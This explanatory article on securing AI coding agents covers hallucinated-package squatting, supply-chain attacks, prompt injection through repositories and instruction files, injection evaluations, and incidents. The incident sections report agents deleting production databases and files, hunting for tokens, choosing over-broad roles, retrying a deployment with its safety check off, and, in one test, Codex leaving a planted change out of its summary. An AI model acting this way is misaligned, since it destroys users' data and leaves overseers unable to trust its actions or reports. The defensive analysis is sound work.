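Language models sometimes name packages that don't exist. An attacker can register such a name, upload malicious code under it, and wait for someone to install it. This is called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

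The best-known measurement of how often models invent package names was presented by Spracklen and colleagues at USENIX Security in 2025. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. Of the packages the models recommended, 19.7% did not exist, and *PackMonitor* (2026) gives the number of distinct invented names as 205,474. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back in every repeat. An attacker could therefore run the same prompts to find names that models are likely to invent again.

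That rate is now out of date for leading models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The share of packages they mentioned that didn't exist ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. In the older study, commercial models averaged 5.2% and open models 21.7%, so most of the improvement came from open models catching up. All five newer models invented packages more often in Python than in JavaScript.

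An invented package name is usually harmless, because the registry returns an error and the agent looks for another package. It becomes dangerous if somebody registers the name, because the install then succeeds and the agent sees no error. Agents that can search the registry first may invent fewer names, though Churilov tested the models without search.

Such registrations are uncommon. Churilov found 2,282 package names that models had invented, and about six months later 25 of them had real packages. He found malware in one, found two empty, and did not inspect the other 22. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had hosted malware, which the registries had since removed.

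Churilov also accidentally published his most dangerous package names, the 104 that all five models invented. The list was public for six months, and outsiders registered only one of the names, about the same rate as for unpublished names. The sample is too small to rule out that publication had a modest effect, but attackers evidently didn't rush to use the list.

Checking that a package exists doesn't solve the problem. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a developer's own computer and found that half of the suspect names already belonged to packages on PyPI. These were poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. One was `pil`, which is easy to confuse with the popular image library Pillow because Python code imports Pillow as `PIL`.

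The clearest real case is `react-codeshift`, a name that combines those of two existing tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered it on 14 January 2026, before an attacker did. By then, 237 GitHub repositories contained instructions to run it. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces them all to one commit from October 2025 that added 47 model-written skills to a public collection. Other people copied the files, and one translated them into Japanese.

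The instructions used `npx`, which downloads a package and runs it in one step. Eriksen's empty package got the usual burst of downloads from automated scanners on the first day, then one to four downloads a day. He attributes these later downloads to agents following the instructions. That is plausible, but some may have come from people or late scanners, since the requester can't be identified from download counts. Nobody was harmed, and no major project had copied the files.

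### Three incidents from 2026

An attack on a genuine package is more dangerous than one that relies on an invented package name, because the agent doesn't have to make a mistake. LiteLLM, the package in Willison's example, gives programs a common way to call many language models. Attackers compromised it twice in 2026.

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, which quarantined them after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the code appears to have searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, and sent what it found to models.litellm.cloud, a domain the company doesn't own. Some victims installed LiteLLM only because another package depended on it. The company believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that it used in its release process.

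A sandbox with a strict allowlist would have stopped that upload. But in an interactive session, Claude Code would have prompted the developer to allow models.litellm.cloud during the LiteLLM install, and many people would probably have agreed.

One of the two versions also installed a `.pth` file. If the project's Python environment was inside the workspace, as it often is, the sandbox's file limits would have allowed this. The developer's next test run in an ordinary terminal would then have started the malware outside the sandbox. A sandbox protects well against this attack only if the developer also runs the project inside it, or discards the environment before running the project elsewhere.

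In March, users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were unaffected because the image fixed the exact version of everything it contained. On 21 October, attackers compromised the release process and published version 1.107.0 on PyPI and as a Docker image. Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues (2026) report in *Contained* that this version stole credentials and loaded tools for running code remotely. They had withdrawn it by that evening, and earlier versions were safe. A sandbox would have limited the damage on a laptop much as in March, but companies often run LiteLLM on a server, which a developer's sandbox doesn't cover.

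On 29 October, Cursor's extension marketplace distributed a malicious version of Anthropic's official Claude Code extension for about 11 hours, to at most 5,000 users. The extension ran as soon as the editor loaded it. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that it added the attacker's key to the list of SSH keys allowed to log in to the machine, opened a tunnel to the attacker's server, and set itself to restart after a reboot. It also sent out machine details and the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like secrets.

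The attacker could log in only if the machine's SSH service was running, and on most Macs and Windows computers the extension lacked the administrator rights to start it. Microsoft said the company had confirmation from Anthropic that Anthropic's systems were not breached, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026).

A sandbox around the agent's commands would not have helped here, because an editor extension runs outside it. If the same code had run as a sandboxed command, ordinary file limits would have stopped it from changing the SSH key list. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, recommends boundaries that cover the editor as well as the agent's commands. In practice, that means running both in a virtual machine or on a remote machine.

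The third incident was a flaw in npm's Trusted Publishing feature, which lets a project's release process publish packages without a stored password. Bloom Security found that npm identified the trusted repository by its name instead of its permanent ID, so anyone who obtained an abandoned name could in principle publish as the original project. More than 1,500 packages, with over 10 million downloads between them, were vulnerable, but no theft was reported. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that GitHub, which runs npm, released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom told it about the flaw.

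Attackers have abused the same feature through a different weakness. On 28 August, someone published ten malicious versions of a package with 671,000 monthly downloads. SafeDep found that any GitHub user could start the project's release process by opening a pull request and commenting "npm publish" on it. Such a release looks exactly like a normal update to an agent, and a sandbox can only limit what the package's code does after installation.

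### How often a developer meets a malicious package

There is no good public figure for the number of malicious packages per install. Raw counts of malicious packages are a poor substitute, since they include packages that most developers will never install. OpenSourceMalware reports that between October 2024 and January 2025, 25–41% of the malicious packages entering OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities, came from researchers seeking bug bounties.

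Bloom counted about 70 packages a month installed by agents on a typical company computer and nearly 350 on some developers' machines, excluding indirect dependencies. But Bloom sells protection against these risks, and Adebayo's article doesn't give the number of packages that were malicious.

Churilov's results give a rough estimate of the risk from invented names. If 4.5% of the names a model suggests don't exist, and one in 2,282 invented names leads to malware, the chance is about one in 50,000 per suggested name. If all 25 registered names had been malicious, it would be about one in 2,000. Both figures give equal weight to names a model invented once and names it invents often, and they apply only when the agent chooses a package from memory. Most installs of packages already in the manifest don't carry this risk.

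For compromised releases, a better starting point is how long the bad version stays available. Suppose an agent does one fresh install each working day, 250 times a year, and always takes the newest version. If one of the project's packages is compromised for 40 minutes at a random time that year, the agent has about a 1.9% chance of installing the bad version. If that version stays up for 11 hours, as the tampered extension did, the chance is about 31%.

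Most projects won't contain a compromised package in a given year. If one in twenty does, a developer's chance of installing a malicious version is between 0.1% and 1.6% a year. The one in twenty is a guess, and the result is proportional to it. The estimate also assumes attacks are timed at random, though attackers can choose busy hours, and it ignores packages that stay malicious for months. It is still more useful than a count of incidents, because developers can replace each assumption with facts about their own project.

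This is only the chance of running the malware, and the harm depends on what the malware can reach. On a laptop with production keys, one infection could do far more harm than years of a sandbox's inconveniences.

### Cheaper ways to control packages

Four common controls reduce the chance that an agent installs malicious code. They are less of a burden than most sandboxes, and some also protect the finished product.

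**A lockfile** records the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency, usually with a fingerprint of its contents. The command `npm ci` installs exactly what the lockfile lists, while an ordinary `npm install` can add or change entries. A project that had locked LiteLLM at version 1.82.6 could have reinstalled it safely during the March attack. But a lockfile doesn't show whether a package the agent is adding for the first time is safe, and it doesn't apply to a tool fetched with `npx` from outside the project. Most projects already have a lockfile, so using it properly takes almost no extra work.

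Developers can also turn off install scripts, which would have stopped the script in the attack on 170 packages from running during installation. It would have done little against the LiteLLM attack, where the malicious code was in an ordinary program file and, in one version, also in a `.pth` file. Some legitimate packages won't work until the developer allows their scripts. A check that only looks for suspicious install scripts is easier to evade. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* reports that 57 malicious npm packages hid their trigger in `binding.gyp`, a file of build instructions.

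**A delay before accepting new versions** probably gives the most protection for the effort of the four. A project that refused any release less than a week old would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks. The delay works because security companies and registries inspect new releases even if most developers wait to install them. It fails against malware that nobody finds or removes. OpenSourceMalware mentions a malicious package, with 168,000 downloads, that stayed on npm after someone reported it. A delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so Thoughtworks recommends a faster route for verified ones.

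A private mirror is a company's own copy of a registry. If it offers only packages that somebody has approved, an invented package name fails to install. The company can also apply the delay there for everyone. A mirror takes the most work of the four, because someone has to run the server and answer requests for new packages. A mirror that copies every new release automatically offers much less protection.

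| Control | Bad new version of a package already in use | Invented name that an attacker has registered | Hostile code in the finished product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockfile | Stops it until someone updates | No protection | Stops bad updates until someone accepts one |
| Install scripts off | Stops only the code that runs at installation | Same | No protection |
| One-week delay | Stops it if someone finds and removes it within the week | Little protection if the package is older | Stops what others find in time |
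| Mirror with approved packages only | Stops it if new versions also need approval | Stops it unless someone approves the package | Stops it if the approval process catches it |
| Sandbox | Limits theft and damage during the agent's run | Same | No protection |

In an established project, the agent may rarely need a new package. If it installs only from the lockfile, and the team waits a week before adding new releases to that file, most short-lived attacks never reach the laptop. A sandbox then adds little protection against malicious packages, although the developer may still want one for other reasons. The 0.1–1.6% estimate above doesn't apply to such a project, because it assumes every install takes the newest version.

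In a prototype, the agent may add several packages a day and choose some from memory. The lockfile gives no protection when a package is first installed, and few people would wait for a company to approve each one. A delay still helps, but the sandbox is much more useful in a prototype, especially with a short allowlist and no real credentials in the project.

The agent can also undo some of these controls. It can edit the lockfile, and it can change the rule about install scripts if that rule is in the project's own settings. It may make these changes innocently, to get past an error. It can also bypass a mirror if its commands can still connect to the public registry. Blocking every registry except the mirror prevents this, so network isolation is useful even to a company that already has good package controls.

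Delaying updates can prevent attacks that a command sandbox can't, such as the tampered Claude Code extension. The malicious version was available for about 11 hours, so an editor set to delay extension updates by one day would have skipped it.

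## Working in repositories written by strangers

Suppose the developer wants the login code to refresh expired tokens and finds a small GitHub project that already does this. They clone it and ask the agent to explain how it works, then run the project's tests. The agent is now reading text and running code written by a stranger, and either can cause harm.

### Hostile text and hostile code

A stranger can plant a prompt injection in the README, a code comment, an issue or the git history, but it works only if the model follows it. A repository can also contain code that does damage when it runs, regardless of the agent's assessment of it. Such code can be in build steps, tests, or settings that make an editor or agent run a command when it opens the project.

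Even a model that resists every planted instruction doesn't protect the developer from tests that contain malicious code. The developer asked the agent to run the tests, so there is no suspicious instruction for it to refuse.

Agent instruction files, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, are particularly risky because agents treat them as trusted context about a project's conventions. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) cites earlier tests in which attacks using poisoned instruction files in AI code editors succeeded 41% to 84% of the time, depending on the attacker's goal. Some products stop the agent from changing its configuration files, but that doesn't help if the files came with the stranger's repository.

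Hostile code can also write an instruction file itself. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a malicious library created an AGENTS.md file when it detected that it was running inside Codex. The developer had asked only for a new greeting. Codex followed the file, added a five-minute delay to the program, and left the delay out of its description of the change. Codex had no internet access throughout the test. OpenAI replied that the attack adds little to the risk of a compromised dependency, which is fair because the library could have edited the program directly. But reviewers may look less closely at a change that the agent made and described.

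Text can also lead an agent to harmful code that isn't in the repository. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a demonstration by Mozilla's security researchers in which a repository had ordinary setup instructions and a package that failed on first use and recommended another command. That command fetched the harmful code from the attacker, who then controlled a shell on the developer's machine. Reading every file beforehand would not have revealed the harmful code. Network isolation with a short allowlist would probably have stopped the attack, because it depended on contacting the attacker's server.

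### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

The most favourable published figures on prompt injection come from an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. For each model and setting, Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each (720 attempts). An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

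| Models | With the automatic reviewer | Without a reviewer or prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0 of 720 for each model | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

If the 0.09% covers the same three Claude models, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts. The models therefore resisted nearly every attack on their own, leaving almost none for the reviewer to catch. The reviewer helped more in Codex, where it cut successful attacks from about 137 to 42.

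Anthropic paid for the test and published the results, but didn't have access to the scenarios. The attacks had been tuned on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and not on any of the models in the table. This could have made the newer Claude models look worse, if they share Opus 4.7's weaknesses, or better, if Anthropic had since fixed them.

Both products also used the same browser tools, which Trajectory Labs had built, so the test left out the safeguards in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own browser extensions. The OpenAI model did worse on browser tasks, so the 5.83% may be a poor guide to the risk for an agent that only reads a repository. OpenAI also released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

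Ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent tests, so the relevant sample size is the 72 scenarios. With no successes in 72, the true share of similar scenarios that would work could still be as high as about 4%.

### Whether independent tests agree

Nakibly and Babo (2026) came closest to the same result in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*. They collected 43 real attacks from GitHub issues and pull requests and replayed them on five models with simulated tools. Four models, including three recent Claude models, never carried out the planted instructions. The fifth, a small, fast model called GPT-5.6 Luna, carried out eight of the 43 at least in part. Each model gave only one response per attack, so the test could not cover attacks that needed several steps.

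Inspect Evals' *CodeIPI* hides instructions in 35 bug-fixing tasks. In April 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the instructions in 88.6% of tasks, compared with 68.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 97.1% for GPT-4.1. The instructions worked more often in issues and code comments than in READMEs, probably because an agent has to read issues and comments closely to fix the bug. The maintainers later corrected how the test detects leaked secrets, so the published scores may be slightly too high.

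*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates cover all 41 scenarios, only 15 of which involved coding.

Two other results conflict more directly with the zeros. Willison (2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. Rehberger claims it works 80% of the time. The attack gets the agent to unpack an archive and run code that loads a hostile file from it. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes another attack, which made agents run hostile code when they were asked to assess the security of a third-party library. It worked on Claude Code in auto mode, including with Sonnet 5, and on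 Codex with its reviewer.

These findings are compatible. Recent leading models usually resist attacks written for another model, but a skilled person who studies one product can still find an attack that works on it. An attacker needs only one working attack, so Rehberger's result matters even though his 80% is his own figure for a single attack and can't replace the Trajectory Labs result as an average.

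### Attackers who adapt, and how rare attacks are

A fixed test measures how often a set of existing attacks succeeds. An attacker can install the same agent, try thousands of variants in private, and publish only the one that works. If one variant in a thousand works, a test of 72 variants has a 93% chance of finding none that work. An attacker who tries 3,000 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, and can then put it in every repository they control. In the public competition, successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that people were running out of ideas.

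*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports tests of these attacks against Gemini 4 Argon. The attacker is a group of 16 agents that share notes while they refine an attack. The attack succeeds if the target model makes a particular tool call unrelated to the user's request. With up to 150 tries per scenario, attackers built on three smaller Gemini models failed in all 100 scenarios. When the attacker was also built on Argon, the target resisted in 87 scenarios with up to 150 tries and in 66 with up to 320.

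The tasks involved general tool use rather than coding specifically, and most of the planted instructions asked for harmless actions, which a model may carry out more readily than a request to steal keys. The researchers also switched off Gemini's external defences. The 66% therefore doesn't predict how a complete coding product would perform, but it does undermine any guarantee based on the earlier perfect score.

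Separate filters are also less effective against attacks that adapt to them. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that one filter blocked every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of attacks succeeded once they could adapt. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured success rates of up to 50% for adaptive attacks on defences that had done well on fixed tests. Both results come from small models. Tests on complete products would be more useful, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public bounty for attacks on them.

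Most repositories, however, contain no attack. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that is hidden from human readers but visible to agents. They found 43 attacks, or one in every 3.3 million items. Four READMEs from the two million most-starred repositories contained attacks, and two of those were copies. They found none in the READMEs of 250,000 new repositories. An agent that read 1,000 of the popular READMEs at random in a year would have about a 0.2% chance of encountering an attack, and the attack might not work.

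The search counted only hidden text, so it missed visible instructions, agent instruction files, and hostile code. Attackers also choose their targets. Of the 43 attacks, 19 were in repositories belonging to six large technology organisations. The low rate is good reason not to worry much about browsing well-known projects. It is less reassuring when a stranger sends a developer a repository and asks for help with it, because the stranger may have chosen that developer as a target.

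### Reading a repository without running it

If the agent only reads the token project, hostile tests and build steps can't do anything. Hostile text can still make the agent's explanation wrong, which a sandbox can't prevent, or persuade the agent to run a command. If the agent runs one, the sandbox can stop it from changing the developer's startup files or uploading keys to an unknown site.

The developer can get much of this protection with less effort by denying the agent shell commands and web requests while it reads the repository. Asking the agent not to run anything is weaker, because it may do so anyway. In the AI Now Institute's demonstration, the user asked for a security assessment, and the agent still ran the attacker's code.

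Some agents have also run a repository's code before reading any of it. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) describes eight flaws that Manifold Security disclosed in seven command-line agents, including Claude Code, in September 2026. A project's git settings can name a program for git to run, and the agents triggered that program when they used git to check the project's state. The program ran outside the agent's sandbox and without approval. In Claude Code, it ran before the developer had answered the prompt about trusting the folder.

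An ordinary clone doesn't copy those settings, but a zip file or shared folder can include them. A command sandbox adds no protection against this attack. NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the whole editor, including its hooks and startup scripts, and doing so would also contain the program. Denying commands is probably enough for a well-known project that the developer clones normally. It is safer to open a stranger's zip file in a virtual machine with no credentials.

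### Running its tests

A sandbox is much more valuable when the agent runs the stranger's tests. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted hostile code in copies of 20 real repositories and gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, four kinds of task. The agent could run any command without approval. An attack counted as successful if a planted secret reached a simulated attacker's server.

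| Task | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

Agents rarely questioned a poisoned test file before running it. In one comparison, they warned the user about 8% of the time when running tests and 31% of the time during installations. When fixing a bug, they inspected and ran less of the project, so they were less likely to reach the hostile code. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attacks best, but it too was most vulnerable when running tests.

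Adding security rules to the agent's instructions produced more warnings but didn't clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run. A strict allowlist would have blocked the upload whether or not the agent noticed the attack. The percentages apply only to repositories that already contain hostile code, and most repositories don't.

A sandbox usually doesn't prevent damage to the workspace, but that matters little here because the workspace is a copy of somebody else's project, which the developer can delete and clone again. If they keep the clone outside their own project and block reads elsewhere on the disk, hostile tests can expose little. Installing the project's packages may require access to a registry, but a single test run needs few other exceptions. For unfamiliar code, the protection is well worth the setup, as long as the developer doesn't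 then rerun the tests in an unsandboxed terminal.

### Reviewing an outsider's pull request

Suppose the login project is public, and a stranger submits a pull request that changes auth.ts and its tests. The developer asks the agent to review it on a laptop that holds cloud credentials and a GitHub token. The agent has to read the stranger's text and may run the stranger's code on the same machine as secrets worth stealing.

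Attackers target this kind of work. Of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found, 24 addressed a specific agent that the project used for tasks such as sorting issues or reviewing code. Nineteen tried to steal the agent's secrets. One of these looked like an ordinary bug report on Google's Gemini CLI project but contained hidden instructions for the project's agent to run a command that would expose its access token. Only four of the 43 were in pull requests, though the search didn't cover hostile code in the proposed changes.

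If the agent runs the changed tests, the sandbox can keep them from reading the cloud credentials or contacting unknown sites. It does less to protect the review itself. To post comments, the agent needs a connection to GitHub and a GitHub token, and a hijacked agent could use both to approve the change or publish private code. Eight of the 43 attacks tried to alter an agent's verdict or labels, which requires no file or connection that the sandbox blocks.

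Nakibly and Babo recommend giving such agents only the secrets and write access they need, never letting the agent's verdict alone open a security gate, and removing outsiders' hidden text before the agent reads it. In their replay, removing all hidden comments stopped every attack, but doing so would also remove legitimate instructions that projects hide there for their own agents.

The developer should read any changes to instruction files or agent settings before starting the agent on the stranger's branch. The safest approach is then to have the agent read the change on the laptop, with shell commands denied and no GitHub token, and to run the tests separately on a machine without credentials. The developer can then post the comments personally, which takes a minute and prevents a hijacked agent from approving the change.

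## Long runs without supervision

Suppose the login code now works, and the developer asks the agent to move the whole project to a new way of storing sessions. The job will take hours, so the developer approves the plan and goes to bed. The project contains no strangers' code and needs no new packages, but the agent can still do damage through an overeager action or a mistake. In a long run, it takes more actions and meets more obstacles that it may try to work around. The developer may not notice an error until morning.

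### How long agents run on their own

Most runs are short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, exceeded by one run in a thousand, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions, found a median of about 20 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes. At Anthropic's January rate, a developer who made 50 requests every working day would leave the agent alone for 45 minutes or more about a dozen times a year.

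Anthropic's figures cover only interactive sessions, so they miss many of the longest runs. They are also becoming outdated. In August 2026, Anthropic described its newer models as practical to leave running for hours and cited Nuro, a customer whose research agents work overnight and return finished pull requests.

A run's number of actions matters more than its length in time. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 4,265 sessions of everyday Claude Code and Codex use by 43 developers. The median session had 25 tool calls, the 90th percentile had 176, and the 99th had 1,438. In many of the longest sessions, the user kept returning with new requests, so the agent wasn't running unattended. For a single request, the median was two tool calls and the 99th percentile was 113.

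### The chance of at least one harmful action

If each action has the same probability p of doing harm, and the actions are independent, the chance that n actions all pass without harm is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one harmful action is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 in 10,000 and the overnight job takes 2,000 actions, the chance of harm is 1 − 0.9999^2,000, or about 18%. The table gives the result for other values of p and for the session lengths in *TraceLab*.

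| Actions | p = 1 in 100,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (median session) | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 176 (90th percentile) | 0.2% | 1.7% | 16% |
| 1,438 (99th percentile) | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| 2,000 (overnight job) | 2.0% | 18% | 86% |

The answer depends almost entirely on p, which is a guess, but data from Anthropic allow a rough check. Anthropic had a model classify nearly a million tool calls made through its public API, some by agents that don't write code, and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. If only irreversible actions do lasting harm, a p of 1 in 10,000 means that one in 80 irreversible actions is a harmful mistake. That seems too high for an agent editing a local project, but more plausible for one working on live systems.

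An automatic reviewer lowers p. Anthropic's reviewer stopped 83% of the overeager actions in a small sample. If a reviewer stopped the same share of all harmful actions, the 18% would fall to about 3%.

By the formula, eighty sessions of 25 actions each carry the same 18% chance as one run of 2,000 actions. A long run is more dangerous per action only if p rises during the run, or if an error does more damage because nobody is there to notice it.

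### Why one mistake leads to others

Real actions aren't independent. An agent that mistakes a shared database for a private test copy may act on that mistake many times. Suppose one run in 100 starts with such a mistake, 1% of the actions in that run do harm, and no other run does any. The average is still one harmful action in 10,000, but only about 1% of overnight runs go wrong, compared with 18% if actions were independent. Each bad run contains about 20 harmful actions.

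If the average stays the same, clustering makes bad runs rarer but more destructive. This favors fixed limits, because a sandbox blocks the twentieth attempt to write outside the workspace just as it blocked the first.

But the average may not stay fixed. If p doubles halfway through the 2,000 actions, the chance of harm rises from 18% to 26%. p could rise if the agent shortens its history and loses a limit the developer set in conversation. Zhu and colleagues found that agents shortened their history in 9.7% of sessions, and did so nearly four times on average in those sessions. In 86.5% of cases, the agent was in the middle of a request.

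It is less clear whether agents generally get worse as a run goes on. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes an experiment in which the agent followed its specification, tested its work and repaired failures as it went. Such repairs can make a long run's code better than a short run's, but they can't restore deleted data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, a cloud hosting company, argues more pessimistically that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake and sometimes makes things worse. Neither account measures how often this happens.

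### Access the task needed

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases where its agents went too far, and has published several examples, some of them adapted. Anthropic doesn't say whether the agents were sandboxed. The right-hand column below assumes a common sandbox setup, with a short allowlist and writes limited to the workspace.

| What the agent did or tried to do | Would a sandbox have stopped it? |
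|---|---|
| Searched settings files and environment variables for other tokens after a login error | Only if the developer had hidden them |
| Uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster | Only if the task didn't require a connection to the cluster |
| Tried to share a script through GitHub's public snippet service | Yes, unless the allowlist included GitHub |
| Deleted branches from a git server after misreading an instruction | No, if the agent could already push there |
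| Tried to cancel the job whose name was closest to what the user had said | No, because cancelling any job takes the same access |
| Retried a deployment with its safety check turned off | No, if the agent was supposed to deploy |
| Attempted to change the structure of a production database | Only if the agent had no password or no connection to it |

In August, Anthropic described three more actions, all of which auto mode's reviewer had stopped. In the first, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A sandbox would probably have blocked this too, since the task gave the agent no reason to contact a public site. But if the sandbox's allowlist had included that site for another purpose, the sandbox would have let the report through.

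The second happened in a long session, when Claude attempted to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of containers that run together on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs using hundreds of GPUs. A sandbox on the engineer's machine would not have prevented either action, assuming the agent had access to the cluster for its work.

In the third case, the request was for read-only access to billing data, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Anyone who can create a narrow role can often create a broad one, so a sandbox would have allowed this too. The cloud provider could have refused the broader role if the agent's credentials had allowed it to grant only certain roles.

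A sandbox helps when an overeager agent tries to access something its task doesn't require, but does little when the agent misuses access it was meant to have. Three of these ten actions followed an obstacle: a login error, a failed safety check and a failed upload. A sandbox adds more obstacles, so it may lead an agent to try more workarounds. The sandbox will block most of these, but one that uses a valid token may succeed.

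### Deletions outside the workspace

A sandbox is easiest to justify as protection against accidental deletion on the developer's own computer. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user describes asking Codex to remove unnecessary files from a project directory, after which it started deleting the C: drive. The user noticed only when errors appeared for files that Windows blocked it from deleting, and estimates the loss at 700 GB. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026) recounts a similar case from December 2025, in which Claude Code cleaned up an old repository with a command that ended in `~/`, which also deleted the home directory. Docker sells sandboxes and benefits from such stories, but a working restriction on deleting files outside the project directory would have prevented both losses.

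In a later post in the same forum thread, a user reports that a friend lost everything in the Documents folder on a Mac on 22 September 2026, although the session log showed the setting that confines writes to the workspace. The report is unverified. The restriction may have failed, the workspace may have covered more than the friend realised, or something other than Codex may have deleted the files.

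An agent can also delete files unintentionally by following links between folders. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that was rebuilding a test environment containing links to a developer's live files. The agent treated the links as ordinary folders and deleted what they led to. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* identifies the agent as Claude Code. A sandbox that checks a file's real location could have stopped the deletion if the live files were outside the permitted directories.

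### Deletions inside it

Alexandre Gaubert, a programmer at the software company Mergify, had about 30 git worktrees in his project, several with unfinished work. In *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees* (2026), he describes asking Claude Code to remove one whose directory had already disappeared. Claude Code removed it with the `--force` option, then offered to clear out the worktrees he no longer needed. He replied, "Yeah go ahead."

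Claude Code then reused `--force` in a loop that removed every worktree. Without that option, git refuses to remove a worktree that contains uncommitted changes. The option was reasonable for the first removal, but in the loop it deleted everything Gaubert had written since his last commits. The branches and their commits survived.

All the worktrees were inside the project, where a sandbox normally permits deletion. It would have made no difference.

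### Deletions on remote systems

*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by a developer who blogs as alexeyondata, gives the most detailed account of a chain of errors. In February 2026 he was using Claude Code with Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a state file. The state file was on his old computer, so Terraform found no record of the existing systems and started building duplicates. He stopped it and asked Claude to delete only the duplicates.

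Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the new machine. Claude unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production systems of his course website. It then proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. That sounded logical to him, and he let Claude run it. The command deleted the live database and its automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of students' work.

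The agent had been given valid credentials to manage these systems, so a sandbox that allowed the job would also have allowed the deletion. Each step looked sensible given the one before, and the person watching missed the critical step.

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that in April 2026 Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. By Abdelwahab's account, the agent was working on something unrelated, found a Railway token stored on the user's computer, and used it to delete the data. A sandbox could have prevented this by hiding the token or blocking the connection to Railway. But many sandboxes leave files outside the workspace readable, and a developer who deploys to Railway may well have allowed its address.

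Instructions are a weak substitute for sandbox limits. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from Replit, a programming platform, deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives during a declared freeze on all changes.

Companies sometimes dispute that the agent was the cause. Docker describes a 13-hour outage of an Amazon cost-tracking service in December 2025, which the Financial Times traced to Amazon's Kiro agent deleting and rebuilding its environment. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, which did give too much access, and said that any tool or person could have caused the same problem.

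None of the three best-documented cases (Gaubert, alexeyondata and PocketOS) is known to have come from an overnight run. Gaubert lost his worktrees in about 30 seconds, and alexeyondata was at the keyboard throughout. Supervision helps only if the person understands the command before it starts. Long runs are still rare, so they are probably underrepresented, but these cases suggest that developers should worry more about what an agent can delete than about how long it runs.

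### Getting the data back

Version control is the easiest protection against damage in the workspace. Committing everything before a run takes seconds, and if the agent commits after each step, the developer can return to any of those points. The main drawback is a cluttered history, which the developer can tidy up later. The developer still needs a copy on a server, because an agent can damage the local git repository too. This happened in the case of the 48,000 files, where SC Media UK reports that the history was unrecoverable.

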